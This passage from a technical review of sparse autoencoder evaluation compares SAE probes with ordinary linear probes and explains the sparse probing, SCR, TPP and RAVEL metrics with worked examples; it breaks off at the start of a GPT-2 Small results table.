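The team compared the two toolkits using a procedure it called the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, it picked the method with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. Adding the SAE probe changes which method is picked and lowers the recorded AUC from 0.89 to 0.87. An extra method therefore helps only if its validation score reliably predicts its performance on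 new data.

This procedure needs reliable validation data, so when labels were wrong or the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts, the team instead compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe.

| Condition | What the team varied | Comparison | Outcome for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing (up to 1,024 balanced training examples) | Quiver | Chosen on 14 of 113 datasets; slight fall in average AUC |
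| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Direct | Worse on average |
| Covariate shift | Test texts of a different kind, on 8 tasks | Direct | Often worse |

The procedure picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets in some settings, but they did not raise the average. With very few training examples, many methods had perfect validation scores and the team broke ties in favour of SAE probes, so being chosen there means little. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that including several SAE probes gives them more chances to score well in validation by luck. However, when the team directly compared the best SAE probe with the best baseline on test data, the baselines still did better. The team repeated every condition except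 covariate shift on Llama-3.1-8B and again found no average benefit, although SAEs did better on a few datasets.

A latent for "living room" shows how an SAE probe can fail when the texts change. On English sentences, this latent alone detected the phrase with an AUC of 0.99. When the team translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. The latent was most active on the English phrase and did not fire on the French translation at all. Its automatically generated description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", did not indicate that it would miss the French phrase. Removing latents whose descriptions looked irrelevant helped on two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the loss caused by the change of texts. The probes therefore failed mainly because the relevant latents did not generalize, rather than because a few irrelevant ones were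 included.

#### Longer texts and stronger baselines

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Their probes used each latent's highest value across the text, so they could use information from every token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same method on a random sample of their datasets. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baseline on 2.2% of datasets, and using the highest values instead raised the share to 19.6%.

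But the baseline still saw only one token. The team therefore gave it access to the whole text through a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t \,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The learned vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ determines how its activation counts towards the answer. When the baselines could also use this probe, and both sides could choose between one token and the whole text, the share of SAE wins fell to 8.7%. These percentages come from few datasets. The paper describes a sample of 60, but the percentages do not match whole numbers of wins out of 60. They would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.

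Another study, by Gallifant and others, reported that SAE probes beat ordinary ones on safety-related datasets. Its probes used every latent, with each one pooled over tokens and then reduced to on or off. Its baselines used only a single token, so the same objection applies. Kantamneni and colleagues got worse performance when they tried the on-or-off step.

#### Finding faults in datasets

People can inspect the inputs to an SAE probe, an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. One latent that fired on ungrammatical text conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or not. Several of the sentences where they conflicted, such as "He will can go", were labeled grammatical but plainly weren't. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. In another dataset, a latent for punctuation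 separated human-written from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop.

In both cases, the team found that it could have discovered the fault by looking at the examples or tokens to which a logistic regression probe responded most strongly. The SAE did keep one advantage on CoLA. When the original label and the vote disagreed, the single latent matched the vote more often than a probe with 128 latents, and both matched it much more often than logistic regression. A single latent has little capacity to fit wrong labels, and the team had hoped to find this kind of benefit. Across all the sentences, though, the three were about equally accurate.

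### What the result means for SAEs and for the score

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. They can only make the activation's information easier for a probe to use. Experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that, with current SAEs, this benefit seldom makes up for the information lost. An ordinary probe is probably the better starting point for anyone who mainly wants to detect a known concept and has labels for it.

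The same experiments are weaker evidence about whether the latents match the model's own concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even the true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, since logistic regression on activations already works well. They also used 16 and 128 latents, while SAEBench's test at k = 1 measures how well a single latent detects a concept. An SAE could represent French with one clean latent and still not improve on a probe on the full activations that detects French almost perfectly.

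Losing to ordinary probes therefore does not invalidate sparse probing as a way to compare SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues call it a diagnostic test and keep it in the suite while acknowledging that baselines outperform SAEs on several of their tasks. But they also report that its scores fall in a narrow range and distinguish poorly between architectures, widths and L0 values. Contrary to the usual pattern, the best scores at k = 1 came from ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEBench's 16k SAEs on their own datasets and saw slightly better results for newer architectures, but the trend was not statistically significant.

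All the SAEs in SAEBench clearly beat a baseline that probes individual channels of the residual stream, meaning single numbers in the activation vector. This baseline scores 0.65 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and is easy to beat. Gurnee and colleagues had explained that, unlike with the neurons they studied, there is no reason to expect a concept to line up with a single residual stream channel, because the model can use any direction equally well. There are also far more SAE latents than channels to choose from.

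Chanin's random control keeps the number of latents the same. He replaced the weights of a 16k Gemma Scope SAE with random ones and adjusted the threshold to keep L0 about the same. On a reduced set of tasks at k = 5, the trained SAE scored 0.858 and the random one 0.744. If the tasks are balanced, so that guessing gives 0.5, the random SAE's gain over guessing is about two-thirds of the trained SAE's. Some of the 16,384 random directions probably lean towards the right concept by chance, and averaging over a text makes a weak signal easier to detect. An SAE can therefore get a respectable-looking score near 0.75 without having learned anything.

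A latent can also score highly by detecting the wrong concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found one latent that separated each of three news topics from its negative examples with an AUC of about 0.99. The same latent perfectly identified short texts in another task, and they concluded that it was responding to length. The best latent for detecting headlines from Barack Obama's presidency was described as firing on strings of numbers. In sparse probing, latents like these can score as well as ones that detect the intended concept, so a high score is more convincing if someone has checked where the chosen latents fire.

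Even if the tasks were faultless, the test would cover very little of an SAE. With 35 tasks and k = 5, it can use at most 175 latents, or 0.3% of those in a 65k SAE. With 113 tasks, it can use at most 565, or 0.9%. The rest could be clear, muddled or dead without changing the score. The decoder doesn't affect the score either, because the probe uses the latents before the SAE decodes them.

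## Erasing a concept: spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation

One latent can detect biographies of nurses very well while dozens of others carry the same information. Sparse probing can't reveal this, because it uses only the latents it selects. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) instead delete the selected latents and measure what a probe can still detect in the activation. The deletion goes through the decoder, so both scores also test the decoder, which sparse probing does not test.

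### From SHIFT to an automatic score

Both scores come from SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method that Samuel Marks and others introduced in 2024 for removing an unwanted cue from a classifier. Their example used biographies from Bias in Bios, which are labeled by gender and profession. Suppose a classifier must tell professors from nurses, but its training data contains only male professors and female nurses. It can use profession, gender or a mixture, and nothing in the training data shows which. The difference appears only on a balanced set that also contains female professors and male nurses.

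In SHIFT, a researcher finds the latents with the largest effect on the classifier, looks at what each one fires on, and ablates those that seem irrelevant to the task. The researcher can then train the classifier a little further on the same biased data. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports that the biased classifier for Pythia-70M was right on 63% of texts in a balanced set. Ablating 55 latents raised this to 88.5%, and further training raised it to 93%, the same as a classifier trained on balanced data from the start.

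A benchmark can't rely on a person to read latents for every SAE. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced TPP and tried two ways of automating that step. In one, they gave a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the five texts that most activated each latent and the five output tokens the latent most promoted, and had it rate the latent's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. The model often gave related latents a 0, so the team counted any rating of 1 or more as a relation. Agreement with human labels on 60 examples was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

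The other method trains a second probe to predict the spurious attribute, here gender, and ablates the latents that matter most to that probe. Claude rated most of these latents as interpretable, especially for SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 100. Scores with and without the judge's filter correlated strongly, at 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP. SAEBench uses this method, which avoids the cost and possible biases of a judge.

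The 2024 paper also found that newer SAEs made SHIFT simpler. The original experiment used 16 ReLU SAEs at different points in Pythia-70M. When Karvonen and colleagues reran it, those SAEs raised accuracy from 59% to 88%, and using a single TopK SAE at layer 4 instead raised it to 90%.

### SCR step by step

SCR begins with a linear probe trained on the model's activations for the biased set. Gender and profession each give the right answer on every training text, so the probe tends to use both. In an invented example, let a positive total mean "nurse" and a negative one "professor":

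| Text about a | From profession latents | From gender latents | Total | Total without gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | +1 | +1.5 | +2.5 | +1 |
| Male nurse | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 (wrong) | +1 |
| Female professor | −1 | +1.5 | +0.5 (wrong) | −1 |
| Male professor | −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −1 |

The probe classifies both kinds of text in the biased set correctly, but only half of the texts in a balanced set. If the gender latents carry no information about profession, removing them makes the probe correct on all of the texts.

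To find those latents, the evaluation trains the gender probe, with weight vector $w$, and gives each latent $i$ an attribution score:

$$I_i = (d_i \cdot w)\,(\bar{h}_i^{+} - \bar{h}_i^{-})$$

The first factor is how far one unit of the latent moves the gender probe's output. The second is the latent's mean activation on texts about women minus its mean on texts about men. Their product is the latent's share of the gap between the probe's average outputs on the two groups. For a linear probe applied directly to the SAE's output, this share is exact. Four invented latents show how the ranking works:

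| Latent fires on | $d_i \cdot w$ | Mean, women | Mean, men | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She" and "her" | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| "He" and "his" | −0.4 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.60 |
| Almost everything | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.08 |
| Hospitals | 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The second factor gives a low rank to the latent that fires on almost everything. The first gives a low rank to the hospital latent, which is more active on texts about women but barely affects the gender probe. SCR zeroes the N latents with the largest absolute attribution.

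Before applying the biased probe again, the evaluation adds back the SAE's reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$. If $L$ is the set of ablated latents, the probe receives

$$x' = \hat{x} - \sum_{i \in L} h_i d_i + (x - \hat{x}) = x - \sum_{i \in L} h_i d_i$$

Adding the SAE's reconstruction error back after ablation gives the original activation minus the contributions of the ablated latents, so any change in the probe's accuracy can come only from the ablation. Karvonen and colleagues describe this error as potentially "large and destabilizing". A poor SAE is still penalized, because any gender information it failed to capture stays in the error term, where ablation can't remove it.

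The last step measures how accurately the biased probe now predicts profession on the balanced set, and puts the result on a common scale:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy before ablation, $A_{\text{abl}}$ its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession without the bias. With accuracies of 0.60 before ablation, 0.74 after it and 0.95 for the unbiased probe,

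$$\text{SCR} = \frac{0.74 - 0.60}{0.95 - 0.60} = \frac{0.14}{0.35} = 0.40$$

Ablation has closed 40% of the gap. A score of 0 means that ablation left accuracy unchanged, and a negative score means that it lowered accuracy. Dividing by the gap makes pairs of professions with different starting points comparable, but it also magnifies small errors when the gap is narrow. An error of 0.01 in $A_{\text{abl}}$ moves the score by about 0.03 in this example, but would move it by 0.10 if the biased probe had started at 0.85.

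#### Which attribute the probe uses

SCR needs a probe that uses both attributes. If the probe ignored gender, removing gender latents would have nothing to correct. On a balanced set, the probe's answer can match both labels on at most half of the texts, those about female nurses and male professors. On the others it matches exactly one. Its accuracies for profession and gender therefore average at most 75%, and what matters is how it divides them. In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues measured both accuracies before ablation and after the best ablation by any SAE:

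| Model and professions | Profession: before, after | Gender: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor / nurse | 0.72, 0.91 | 0.77, 0.52 |
| Pythia-70M, architect / journalist | 0.63, 0.88 | 0.86, 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor / nurse | 0.86, 0.65 | 0.64, 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect / journalist | 0.80, 0.55 | 0.69, 0.94 |

On Pythia-70M the probes relied more on gender, so the team ablated gender latents to improve profession classification. On Gemma-2-2B the probes relied more on profession, so the team reversed the test and ablated profession latents to improve gender classification. Which attribute is called "spurious" is a matter of convention, since either direction tests whether the SAE represents the two attributes separately. The SAEBench paper still names gender as the spurious attribute for the biographies.

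The division also depends on how the probe is trained. With a large batch size on Gemma-2-2B, the probe's accuracy for gender was below 55%, so it contained almost no gender signal. A smaller batch size gave a more even mixture. A high learning rate made both the strength and the direction of the bias vary.

### TPP step by step

SCR requires texts with two labels that occur in all four combinations, which few datasets have, while TPP needs only a set of classes. SAEBench's biography task uses five: accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker. The evaluation trains one probe per profession on the model's activations, to separate that profession from a mixture of the other four, and records each probe's accuracy $A_j$. For dentist, for example, it then ranks the latents by their attribution to the dentist probe, ablates the top N and tests all five probes again. Repeating this for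 each profession gives 25 new accuracies $A_{i,j}$, where $i$ is the profession whose latents were ablated and $j$ the profession whose probe was tested.

The score is the average drop in accuracy on the targeted probes minus the average drop on the others:

$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i = j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \; - \; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

Karvonen and colleagues write the differences in the opposite order, as $A_{i,j} - A_j$. That would give a good SAE a negative score, but the published scores are positive, so they must have intended the formula in terms of drops.

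Ablating the dentist latents might have these effects:

| Probe | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Accountant | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Architect | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Attorney | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Filmmaker | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The other four probes lose 0.04 on average, so the dentist latents contribute 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. If the other professions gave the same result, the SAE's TPP score would be 0.16.

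TPP ranks latents by signed attribution instead of its absolute value because the team wanted only latents that contribute to the targeted class. The formula doesn't quite guarantee this, since a latent also gets a positive attribution when both of its factors are negative. In the gender example, this happens to the latent for "he" and "his", although it fires on texts about men. Similarly, a latent for films could rank high for the dentist probe because it counts as evidence against "dentist". Ablating it would also damage the filmmaker probe, lowering the score.

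Unlike SCR, TPP is not normalised, so the same score means different things on the two metrics. If half of the test texts belong to the targeted class, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so a probe that starts at 0.95 can lose about 0.45. A TPP score of 0.16 is then roughly a third of what is possible. The lack of normalisation also makes it hard to compare TPP across models. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights, and the SAEs for the random copy got the higher TPP scores. They caution that this comparison is misleading because the probes start from a much lower accuracy on the random copy. But a lower start leaves less room to fall, so it can't by itself explain a higher score. Perhaps the weaker probes classify more texts by a narrow margin, so that a small change to the activation changes more of their classifications.

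### Completeness, isolation and zero ablation

According to the SAEBench paper, both scores measure completeness, which is whether a small set of latents fully captures a concept, and isolation, which is whether different concepts have different latents. In TPP, completeness determines how far the dentist probe's accuracy falls, and isolation determines how little the other probes' accuracy falls. In SCR, poor completeness leaves the probe biased, while poor isolation makes it worse at classifying profession. Each score combines completeness and isolation in one number. In TPP, an SAE that lowers accuracy by 0.20 on the dentist probe and 0.04 on the others ties with one that lowers it by 0.16 and 0, although the first is more complete and the second isolates concepts better.

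The invented nurse probe also shows why zero ablation is a harder test than steering. Suppose the gender contribution of +1.5 for female professors comes from five latents that add 0.3 each. Steering can set one of them to a large negative value, so that it contributes −3. The total then falls from +0.5 to −2.8 and the probe predicts "professor", although the other four latents still represent gender as before. Setting the same latent to zero lowers the total only to +0.2, and the probe still predicts "nurse" because ablating one latent isn't enough to remove the gender signal.

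Still, a good score doesn't prove the concept is gone. Ablating two of the five latents lowers the total to −0.1, which is enough for the right answer, but three fifths of the gender contribution remains. The evaluation also doesn't retrain the probe after ablation, and a new probe might well find gender in the remaining latents. Methods designed for concept erasure, such as LEACE, go further and try to remove everything a linear classifier could use. Karvonen and colleagues aimed to turn the task into a measure of progress for SAEs, not to compete with these methods.

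*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) defines the ideal that both scores approximate. If a model $M$ assigns each input $x$ to a concept, then erasing concept $c$ should give a model $M'$ with

$$M'(x) \neq M(x) \text{ if } M(x) = c, \qquad M'(x) = M(x) \text{ if } M(x) \neq c$$

The same paper questions whether setting a latent to zero is the best way to erase a concept. A latent's activations for different concepts often overlap. For example, a latent might fire strongly on dentists and weakly on several other professions, and zero ablation removes both responses. The paper proposes suppressing an activation strongly if its value lies in a range that only the target concept produces, and more gently if other concepts produce it too. SCR and TPP deliberately don't allow this, so an SAE whose latents mix concepts at different strengths scores lower.

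A perfect TPP score may not be desirable. The product classes in SAEBench include both "electronics" and "cell phones and accessories". An SAE could reasonably learn a latent for batteries, and ablating it should affect the probes for both classes.

### Data, settings and the choice of N

Both scores use two of the sparse probing datasets, Bias in Bios and the Amazon reviews. Each review's star rating is its sentiment label.

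| Dataset | Pairs for SCR | Spurious attribute | Classes for TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | Professor / nurse; architect / journalist; surgeon / psychologist; attorney / teacher | Gender | Accountant, architect, attorney, dentist, filmmaker |
| Amazon reviews | Pet supplies / office products; software / electronics; books / CDs and vinyl; toys and games / industrial and scientific | Sentiment | Toys and games, cell phones and accessories, industrial and scientific, musical instruments, electronics |

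The earlier version used two pairs of professions and the same four pairs of products, which the team picked because the biased probe could reach an accuracy of at least 0.6 for both attributes. This keeps the test informative, but the pairs are not a random sample of the concepts a model represents. The number and length of the texts are the same as in sparse probing. Probe training uses 20 passes through the data, a batch size of 16, a learning rate of 0.001 and an L1 penalty of 0.001.

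The SAEBench paper uses N = 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500. Its main results are for N = 20, which Karvonen and colleagues consider a practical number for a person to inspect. They found that the architectures compared similarly for every N from 5 to 50, but not at 500. Chanin adds N = 2 in the 2026 audit and treats N = 10 as the standard setting, so headline figures from the two papers are not directly comparable. His averages over five seeds for two Gemma Scope SAEs show how much the choice matters:

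| N | SCR, 16k latents | SCR, 65k latents | TPP, 16k latents | TPP, 65k latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.048 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.215 | 0.114 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 | 0.138 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 | 0.220 | 0.157 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.400 | 0.345 |

Neither SAE comes close to completeness with a few latents. Ablating 20 closes only a quarter to a third of the gap in SCR, and in TPP it lowers the targeted probe's accuracy by only 5 to 7 percentage points more than that of the other probes. In the narrower SAE, SCR peaks at N = 50, probably because latents further down the ranking also carry information that the probe needs to classify correctly. TPP keeps rising up to N = 500, where the targeted probes must be close to chance accuracy, but 500 latents is far from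 a small set.

There is no principled way to choose N, because nobody knows how many latents a good SAE should use for "dentist". The 2024 paper calls this an open problem. It raises N until the differences between SAEs become statistically significant, which required a larger N for the larger model. This procedure finds an N at which the scores distinguish SAEs, but it can't show that the SAEs with higher scores are better.

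### Two descriptions of the method

The SAEBench paper and the 2026 audit also disagree about the procedure. Karvonen and colleagues write that both scores rank latents by attribution and that the TPP probes are trained on model activations for five classes. Chanin writes in the audit's appendix that SCR ranks latents by the difference in their mean activations, which would leave out the factor $d_i \cdot w$, and that TPP trains its probes on SAE latents for four classes. If latents were ranked by mean difference alone, the hospital latent in the earlier example would come third instead of last, and ablating it would remove information about profession.

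The published evidence favours the SAEBench account. The 2024 paper that introduced the scores gives the attribution formula and says the probes use model activations. The SAEBench paper names five classes for each dataset.

One of Chanin's experiments supports the same conclusion for TPP. He shuffled the decoder directions of a 16k Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired as before but wrote a different latent's direction. This does not affect a probe trained on the latents, and the sparse probing score stayed the same. TPP at N = 10 fell from 0.046 to 0.004, as expected if its probes read activations. The original score varied by about 0.03 between seeds, so the drop is supporting evidence rather than proof. SCR, measured only on biographies in this experiment, fell from 0.208 to −0.002. This confirms that SCR depends on the decoder but doesn't settle how SCR ranks latents, because the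 ablation goes through the decoder in either account.

The disagreement is probably in the wording, not the calculations. Chanin ran SAEBench's evaluations on the same SAE and compared his averages with the developers' published scores. TPP scores differed by at most 0.012. SCR scores differed by 0.004 at N = 10 and by 0.042 at N = 500, where they vary about as much between seeds. The audit's results should therefore apply to the scores as SAEBench computes them.

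### Early checks

Karvonen and colleagues had no known right answer to compare the scores against, so in 2024 they checked whether the scores behaved as a measure of quality should. They expected scores to improve as an SAE trains and to peak at a moderate L0. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, with up to 50 latents ablated, both SCR and TPP scores rose on average during training. SAEs reached 85% of their final SCR score within the first tenth of training, or 20 million tokens. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored higher than ReLU SAEs on both measures, and their SCR scores peaked at an L0 between 20 and 100.

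Unexpectedly, a ReLU SAE with random weights did relatively well on TPP when the team left out the language-model judge. The team attributed this to its L0 of about 9,000, nearly four times the number of dimensions in the activation. Chanin's random SAE, with an L0 of about 125, scored only 0.002 on TPP at N = 10, which fits that explanation. The check on training has held up less well, since Chanin found that both SCR and TPP scores can fall as an SAE trains, and neither reliably tracked the true features on synthetic data.

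### How much the biographies can show

The Alignment Forum post raises the separate concern that removing gender from these biographies may be too easy. In the original experiment, 10 of the 55 ablated latents came from the SAE right after the embedding layer, where an activation depends only on the token and not on its context. Ablating only those 10 gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for all 55. Ablating the other 45 gave 84%, and accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession was 58.5%, compared with 72.3% when ablating the 10 embedding latents. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from latents for particular words.

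The task also did not require an SAE. When pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" were deleted from the biased training texts, an ordinary probe trained on layer 1 of Pythia-70M reached 93.7% accuracy. On layer 4, which the original experiment used, the same method reached 86.5%. A probe trained this way on another model's embeddings, averaged over each text, reached 92.7%. So the bias could be removed without using anything the model had computed from context.

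This is less damaging for SCR than for SHIFT, because a benchmark task doesn't have to be one where SAEs are the best tool. But it does narrow what the score means. An SAE could do well on the biographies by having clean latents for "she", "he" and a few titles, which wouldn't tell us much about whether it can separate concepts that can't be identified from a single word. The post's example of such concepts is doing what a person wants versus doing what looks good to that person. Sentiment in product reviews is a harder case than gender in biographies because people express it in many ways, so SAEBench's four product pairs may be more informative than its four pairs of professions.

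A commenter on *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* replied that SHIFT can expose a spurious cue nobody had noticed, whereas deleting words requires knowing which ones to delete. SCR doesn't test this advantage, because its second probe needs labels for the spurious attribute, so the attribute must be known in advance.

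## RAVEL: changing one attribute of an entity and leaving the rest

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models) measures the effect of an edit using the language model's own answers. SCR and TPP use probes, which can respond to information that the model never uses. For example, RAVEL edits the activation for "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan, then checks whether the model still answers that Parisians speak French. An SAE with separate latents for country and language should make it possible to change the country without changing the language.

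### Entities, attributes and swaps

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares interpretability methods in general, not only SAEs. Its dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with at least four attributes for each type. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. The model has to complete some prompts with an attribute ("Paris is in the continent of"), while other prompts only mention the entity ("Tokyo is a large city"). For each model, the team keeps only the entities and prompts on which that model is usually right, since there is little point in looking for a fact the model hasn't learned.

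The edit is an interchange intervention. The evaluation runs the model on a base prompt about Paris and a source prompt about Tokyo. It then repeats the Paris run with the features that supposedly encode the country set to their values from the Tokyo run. Each feature therefore takes a value that a real input produces, unlike in steering with arbitrary values. However, real text might never produce this mixture of Paris and Tokyo values.

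Let $E$ be the base entity, $E'$ the source entity, and $\hat{y}(x)$ the model's answer to prompt $x$ after the swap. For a target attribute $A$ out of a set $\mathcal{A}$, the scores are

$$\text{Cause} = \Pr\left[\hat{y}(x_A) = A_{E'}\right], \qquad \text{Isolation} = \operatorname*{mean}_{B \in \mathcal{A},\, B \neq A} \Pr\left[\hat{y}(x_B) = B_E\right]$$

$$\text{Disentanglement} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

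Here $x_A$ is a prompt that asks for $A$. When country is the target, the cause score is how often the model answers "Japan", and the isolation score is how often its answers about other attributes, such as language and continent, remain those for Paris.

An edit that changes nothing has an isolation score near 1 and a cause score near 0, so its combined score is about 0.5, or more if the two entities sometimes share the target attribute. Swapping the whole activation gives high cause and low isolation. Between these extremes, Huang and colleagues found that swapping more features generally raised cause and lowered isolation.

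They tested several methods on Llama2-7B, a model from Meta, and reported each method's best layer:

| What the edit swaps | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 0.405 | 0.395 |
| PCA directions | 0.395 | 0.391 |
| SAE latents | 0.486 | 0.468 |
| Single numbers in the activation, chosen by a trained mask | 0.537 | 0.539 |
| Directions trained for the task (MDAS) | 0.601 | 0.656 |

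The SAE did no better than an edit that changes nothing. It was a basic SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per entity type. The team also used a linear classifier to choose its latents, whereas it trained the mask in the fourth row directly on the effects of the swaps. The gap between those two rows may therefore come partly from how the team chose features.

Every method had trouble separating some attributes, such as country from language and latitude from longitude, and the difficult pairs were the same for all five supervised methods. Huang and colleagues suggest that such attributes may not be fully separable in the model. Continent raises a further problem because a country determines its continent. If an intervention changes Paris's country to Japan, the model must still place Paris in Europe to get a perfect score, so a model that keeps its facts consistent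 loses points.

### SAEBench's version

Karvonen and colleagues use two of the five entity types and three attributes for each. For cities these are country, continent and language, and for Nobel laureates they are country of birth, field and gender. They run Gemma-2-2B on all the relevant prompts and keep the 500 entities and 90 templates with the highest accuracy.

The evaluation then encodes the activations for both entities with the SAE. If a name has several tokens, it uses only the last one. A mask determines which latents take the source entity's values. In an invented example with country as the target, the swap might look like this:

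| Latent fires on | Paris | Tokyo | In the mask? | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in France | 3.0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Places in Japan | 0 | 2.5 | Yes | 2.5 |
| The French language | 1.5 | 0 | No | 1.5 |
| The Japanese language | 0 | 1.2 | No | 0 |
| Capital cities | 2.0 | 2.2 | No | 2.0 |

The decoder turns the last column into an activation, which replaces the original at the Paris token. The model then completes the prompt. With these latents, the model should answer "Japan" for the country and "French" for the language. If the SAE had one latent for everything French, no mask could change the country without also affecting the language.

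Nobody labels the latents in advance, so the evaluation has to learn the mask. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, had already applied a trained mask to SAEs, and Karvonen and colleagues follow them. Each latent $i$ gets a trainable number $m_i$, which sets how much of the source value to use:

$$h_i' = (1 - s_i)\,h_i^{\text{Paris}} + s_i\,h_i^{\text{Tokyo}}, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m_i/T}}$$

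The temperature $T$ falls from 1 to 0.0001 during training. At the start, a latent with $m_i = 0.02$ has $s_i = 0.505$, so its new value is an almost even blend of the two. Such blends let training adjust the mask gradually, which a strict choice between 0 and 1 would not allow. At $T = 0.01$ the same latent has $s_i = 0.88$. At $T = 0.0001$ the mask is nearly binary, with $s_i$ almost exactly 1 for this latent and almost exactly 0 for a latent with $m_i = -0.02$.

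Training makes two passes over 7,000 examples with a learning rate of 0.001, and the SAE and the language model stay fixed. The correct answer is the source entity's (Japan) in half of the examples and the base entity's (French) in the other half, so training rewards both cause and isolation. The evaluation then scores the mask on 3,000 separate examples.

### The three scores and the upper reference

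Chanin ran this evaluation five times on the 65k Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The average cause was 0.676 and the average isolation 0.736, so the disentanglement score was

$$\frac{0.676 + 0.736}{2} = 0.706$$

The appendix to his audit defines the terms differently, using "disentangle" for leaving the other attribute unchanged and "isolation" for the combination of this with cause. That can't be right, because his isolation score of 0.736 is higher than both of the scores it would average, 0.676 and 0.706. The appendix also describes the edit as ablation, but zeroing the latents for France would not lead the model to answer "Japan" in particular. The definitions of Huang and colleagues fit the numbers. They also fit the fact that the disentanglement score varies far less between seeds than the two scores it averages.

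Karvonen and colleagues report an upper reference of 0.87 from multitask distributed alignment search (MDAS), a supervised method that doesn't use an SAE. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the activation so that a few of the new coordinates carry the target attribute and the evaluation can swap just those. MDAS trains for cause and isolation together. Karvonen and colleagues trained the rotation jointly with a mask over the rotated coordinates. They judged convergence by inspection and used ten passes instead of two because this method has more parameters to train. A full rotation of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions has about 2.65 million free parameters, while the mask for a 65k SAE has about 65,000.

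If an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, the Gemma Scope SAE covers about 56% of the distance from 0.5 to the reference score of 0.87. That reference isn't a strict maximum, because it comes from a rotation, which is linear. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition with a related task, describes substantial gains from methods with non-linear functions. The best possible score on SAEBench's data could also be below 1, since the city attributes include country and language, which are difficult to separate.

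### Four SAEs against neurons in GPT-2 Small

The supervised reference shows how much better an SAE might do, but not whether using an SAE is better than using none. Chaudhary and Geiger tested this on GPT-2 Small by training the same kind of mask directly on "neurons", meaning the individual numbers in the residual stream activation. They compared this baseline with DAS and four public SAEs: a TopK SAE from OpenAI, a standard ReLU SAE by Joseph Bloom, and two SAEs from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Apollo had trained one to preserve the model's predictions (e2e) and the other to preserve both the predictions and the activations in later layers (e2e+ds).

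The task was to change a city's country and keep its continent, or the reverse. GPT-2 Small knows few such facts, so the team put five worked examples in each prompt and used only cities with single-token names. This left 40 cities. These are the results, in percent, for changing the country:

| Features | Country changes (layer 1) | Continent stays (layer 1) | Average (layer 1) | Average (layer 5) |
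|---|---|---|---|---|
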